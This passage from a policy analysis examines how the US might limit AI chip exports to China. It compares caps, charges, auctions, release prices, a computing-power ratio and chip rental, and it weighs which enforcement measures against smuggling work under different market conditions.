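The Chinese government can also offset a charge by paying it for buyers. In the gentle-harm example, a full subsidy raises exports from 2 or 4 units to 3 or 5, while under a cap it would only raise the price. The subsidy needn't be large if the price gap is small. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) examines a proposed Nvidia chip with half the performance of the B300 at about half the price. It estimates that a training cluster of these chips would cost 20% more than an equally powerful B300 cluster, and concludes that state subsidies could easily cover the difference.

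Beijing can also refuse the chips, as it did with most of the H200s. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reports that Beijing told data centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. According to AI Central, it also told companies to limit Nvidia purchases to their operations abroad, but the American terms required the chips to stay in China, so a company couldn't obey both governments. Weitzman's model has only one regulator. When a second government sets the tighter limit, the American choice between a cap and a charge hardly affects the number of chips sold.

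### Chips that last for years

The damage from carbon dioxide depends on the total amount in the atmosphere, and a few years' emissions add very little to that total, so the harm from each extra tonne is nearly constant over that time. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, reports that studies of this kind of pollution strongly favour a tax.

Chips accumulate too, but much faster. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold each year, as world sales recently have, the latest year accounts for 60% of all the computing power ever sold. One year's exports can therefore move a country far along the harm curve, so the argument for a carbon tax doesn't apply to chips.

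A government that has allowed too few chip exports can allow more next year, but it can't take back chips that it should not have let go. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the controls tightened in 2023. The formula treats exporting too many chips and exporting too few as equivalent errors, but the difference between them is a reason to start with a low limit, whether the government sets it as a cap or through a high charge.

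The American rule for the H200 lets sellers carry unused allowance forward, which economists call banking. Weitzman compares banking with fixed policies in a two-period model where companies can also borrow from the second period's allowance. In this model, one of the two fixed policies, a price or a quantity, always does better than the flexible allowance. A fixed quantity is better when harm rises steeply, because flexibility permits damaging peaks, while a fixed price is better when harm rises gently. But the model leaves out harm from accumulated stocks. Because a chip works for several years, whether it arrives this year or next matters less.

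### Charges, auctions and a release price

A charge is simple for the seller, but its legal basis is disputed. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* finds no precedent for an export fee and notes that the US Constitution bans taxes on exports from the states. The H200 charge takes the form of an import duty, which may avoid that problem. *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that a government should raise revenue through ordinary taxes, not through deals with companies that need its approval.

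Under an auctioned cap, the US government would sell a fixed number of export rights, and a seller would need one for each chip. This would limit the quantity, and the Treasury would still collect the price gap. Each company would only have to know how many rights it held, which would also answer an objection in ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) that no company can know when a country has reached its cap unless somebody adds up every seller's exports, including those of foreign companies.

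An auction would also produce a public price for the right to send one more chip to China, which is better evidence than dealers' quotes in Shenzhen. But Nvidia could raise its Chinese price until the rights were worth almost nothing, as the theory of quota rents predicts. The money would then stay with an American company, so the US government might not mind, though the low auction price would wrongly make it look as if the cap had no effect.

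Auctions give a scarce good to whoever values it most, which is an advantage with pollution permits because the companies that find it hardest to cut emissions buy them. With chips, the highest bidder may be the developer that most worries the US government. A limit on how many chips each buyer can get would help. PC Gamer's *In yet another twist in the US-China chip export fiasco* cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese company, including comparable chips from AMD. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 75,000 H200s could do about 2.3 × 10^26 operations, just under half of the training run described above. The national total would still depend on how many companies received approval, and ten companies could buy up to 750,000 chips.

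A government can combine the two policies by setting a cap and releasing more chips if the price reaches a set level. Weitzman points out that a pure cap and a pure charge are both special cases of this mix, so the best mix can't do worse than either. In the steep-harm example, the best mix is a cap of 0.75 with a release price of 3.75. Buyers get 0.75 units if demand is weak and 1.25 if it is strong, and the net value is 2.125, compared with 2 for the cap alone. The mix gives the ideal quantity in both cases only because demand in this example can take just two values.

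Whether a release price is a good idea for chips depends largely on how many chips smugglers can bring in. In the earlier example, Chinese buyers spend $60 billion a year on chips that cost $30,000 elsewhere, and the legal cap is 500,000 chips. If smugglers can bring in any number at an extra $30,000 each, buyers already get 1 million chips at $60,000. Releasing more legal chips at $60,000 would not raise that total, but it would move up to $15 billion from smugglers to the Treasury. If smugglers can't bring in more than 100,000, the same release price would raise the total from 600,000 to 1 million. A release price therefore adds few if any chips where the controls already act as a price increase, but it would undo a cap that is limiting supply.

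### A fixed ratio of computing power

Some proposals tie China's computing power to America's. In a 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, suggested keeping China's total to 10% of the US total. American companies could sell China chips no more than slightly better than the best it mass-produces, and officials would refuse licences that took the total over the limit. They would estimate Chinese production and computing power every year with help from the intelligence agencies. AI Frontiers proposes a similar rule that would keep US computing power at 8 or 9 times China's. It estimates that the US now has 9 to 12 times as much.

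A ratio works well for harm that depends on how close China comes to the United States. It works less well for other dangers, because a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack is no less dangerous when American companies own more chips. Under a ratio, each chip that Huawei makes also means China can buy one fewer from Nvidia, so Chinese production adds nothing to the country's total until it fills the whole allowance.

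If *U* is American computing power, *R* the target ratio and *D* what China already has, the allowed exports are

exports = *U*/*R* − *D*.

*D* is hard to measure. ChinaTalk estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, but is confident only that its figure is right to within a factor of ten. The table uses an assumed US total of 28 million.

| China's actual total | Room at 10 to 1 | Room at 9 to 1 | Room at 8 to 1 |
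|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 1 million | 1.3 million | 1.7 million |
| 2.8 million | None | 310,000 | 700,000 |
| 4.8 million | None, 2 million over | None, 1.7 million over | None, 1.3 million over |

Uncertainty about China's stock matters far more than the choice between a ratio of 8 to 1 and one of 10 to 1. What counts toward that stock also matters. Moolenaar's total is Chinese production plus chips sold into China, and the letter deals with rented computing power separately. If the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies use abroad are left out, the cap would have room for another million at any ratio.

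Official estimates may also be inaccurate. Moolenaar's letter cites a Commerce Department forecast that Huawei could make up to 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while AI Frontiers reports that SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000. If the additional 600,000 were all Ascend 910Cs, they would equal about 460,000 H100s, more than the whole allowance in the middle row at 9 to 1. AI Frontiers adds that an annual estimate would make such errors worse, because officials would approve or block a year of orders based on one wrong number. It advises officials to choose a stricter ratio if they fear underestimating China more than losing sales.

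### Renting instead of selling

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) recommends keeping the chips under American ownership and renting out access to them. The provider can check its customers and cut them off, and each renewal gives Washington a chance to bargain, whereas a buyer replaces its own chips only every three or four years. Cloud companies would earn money as well as chipmakers.

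Renting also reduces the damage from a mistaken limit. If the United States has allowed China too much computing power, it can reduce the amount when contracts end instead of waiting for chips to wear out. A cloud provider, unlike a chip seller, can also treat training models differently from running them. In his letter, Moolenaar suggests that cloud companies should log each job and block Chinese customers from training the most advanced models. The government could then cap large training jobs and put an hourly charge on the rest.

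The bargaining power depends on short contracts. Chinese customers in South-east Asia had reserved capacity for five to seven years, which is longer than RAND's figure for the life of a chip. Cutting off a customer also doesn't erase a model it has already trained and copied to China. Renting is therefore easier to reverse when customers only run models than when they train them.

Rental also creates an enforcement problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes remote access as an easy option for buyers who can't import chips. The Carnegie Endowment argues that cloud controls will work only if the government can define which services count as exports and enforce that definition by technical means.

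All these designs leave officials some discretion that they can use to bargain. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the number of H200s sold matters more than the decision to sell them. It suggests releasing them slowly and using each shipment as leverage, as Washington did with AI sales to the Middle East, though this only works if Beijing wants the chips.

### Does a wide price gap defeat the cap?

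A tighter cap widens the price gap, which makes more smuggling profitable. Chatham House argues that fast-growing demand for AI makes the controls hard to enforce. It compares the chip trade with the spyware trade, which brokers and resellers reportedly helped to grow despite export controls.

Enforcement can raise smugglers' costs in response. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines ways to check where a chip is. The most promising method measures how long signals take to travel between the chip and trusted servers. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

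CSET concludes that such checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive at a feasible cost, but have serious weaknesses. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of the researchers, describes more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal checks in these scenarios. The simulations measured detection, and the researchers say nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

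ITIF warns that compulsory tracking would let Beijing claim that American chips contain backdoors. It prefers to make location checks a condition of export licences for buyers in countries of concern. That would help with licensed chips but not with smuggled ones, because smugglers don't apply for licences.

The price gap in late 2026 was probably too wide for small added costs to matter. At Shenzhen's asking prices, a smuggler had over $300,000 per chip to cover costs and profit, and another $10,000 in costs would use up little of that. Location checks would do more by exposing the companies that divert chips.

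### Where the next dollar of enforcement should go

The example with a legal cap of 500,000 chips also shows how enforcement should differ between the two models. Suppose first that smugglers can bring in any number of chips at an extra $30,000 each. If enforcement adds $10,000 to that cost, the price in China rises from $60,000 to $70,000 and total purchases fall from 1 million to about 857,000. Closing a single route achieves little, because other smugglers expand at the same cost. Enforcement money should therefore go to measures that make every route more expensive, such as location checks, higher fines and more frequent seizures.

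Now suppose that smugglers can't bring in more than 100,000 chips. The Chinese price is $100,000 per chip, so they make $40,000 on each one after costs. Adding $10,000 to their costs per chip cuts their profit but doesn't keep any chips out. Closing routes that carry half of the smuggled chips reduces the total to 550,000. In this case, the money should go to finding the few companies and insiders who can get large numbers of chips.

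The known cases fit the second situation better, because two alleged schemes account for most of the documented smuggling. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender also reveals past deals, so investigators learn more from it than from seizing a single shipment. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so the United States has to stop the chips before they get there.

A useful check on Megaspeed might have taken little effort. The researcher Chris McGuire recounts in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that the company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singaporean owner took over. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it still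 received chips from Nvidia's other customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

Location checks alone wouldn't solve this problem, because a Chinese-controlled company can keep its chips where it said they would be. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between verifying a chip's location, its user and its use. CNAS (2025) recommends that exporters notify the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a controlled chip is exported, is re-exported or changes owner, which would help identify users. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) traces likely routes through company ownership, Chinese university purchases and transshipment in South-east Asia, so investigators also need purchasing records and trade data.

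If China faces a ceiling on computing power, enforcement also has to limit how many chips it can make itself. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Stopping smuggled memory may therefore matter as much as stopping smuggled finished chips. IFP recommends tighter enforcement of the memory controls and a complete ban on the lithography machines China needs for advanced chips. McGuire expects Congress to pass such a ban by the end of 2026.

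Small changes in smuggling can greatly change the American advantage over China in new computing power. IFP estimated that in 2026 the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China if no American chips reached China, but only about 11 times as much if smugglers diverted 4% of American output. On the same assumptions, it would gain nearly 17 times as much if they diverted 2%.

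The table sets out the priorities and a suitable measure of success for each model.

| | If the controls act as a price increase | If they act as a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | The cost of every smuggled or rented chip | The few routes and inputs that could let supply grow |
| Useful measures | Location checks, seizures, fines | Ownership checks, investigations of large buyers, memory and equipment controls |
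| Sign of success | A wider price gap in completed sales, with stable demand | Fewer H100-equivalents reaching Chinese developers each year |
| Misleading sign | More seizures, which may mean more smuggling | A higher price, which may only mean more demand |

Trade statistics give a rough measure of the quantity of chips smuggled. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If that gap shrank, smuggling might have fallen or moved to another country, so investigators would have to add up the gaps for every likely route.

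Location checks could give a far more precise estimate of smuggling than current ones, at least for chips that support them. Suppose officials checked 1,000 chips at random and couldn't confirm the location of 40. They would estimate that 4% of chips were unaccounted for, with a margin of error of just over one percentage point. Some of those chips would only be switched off or broken, so inspectors would have to visit a few of the sites.
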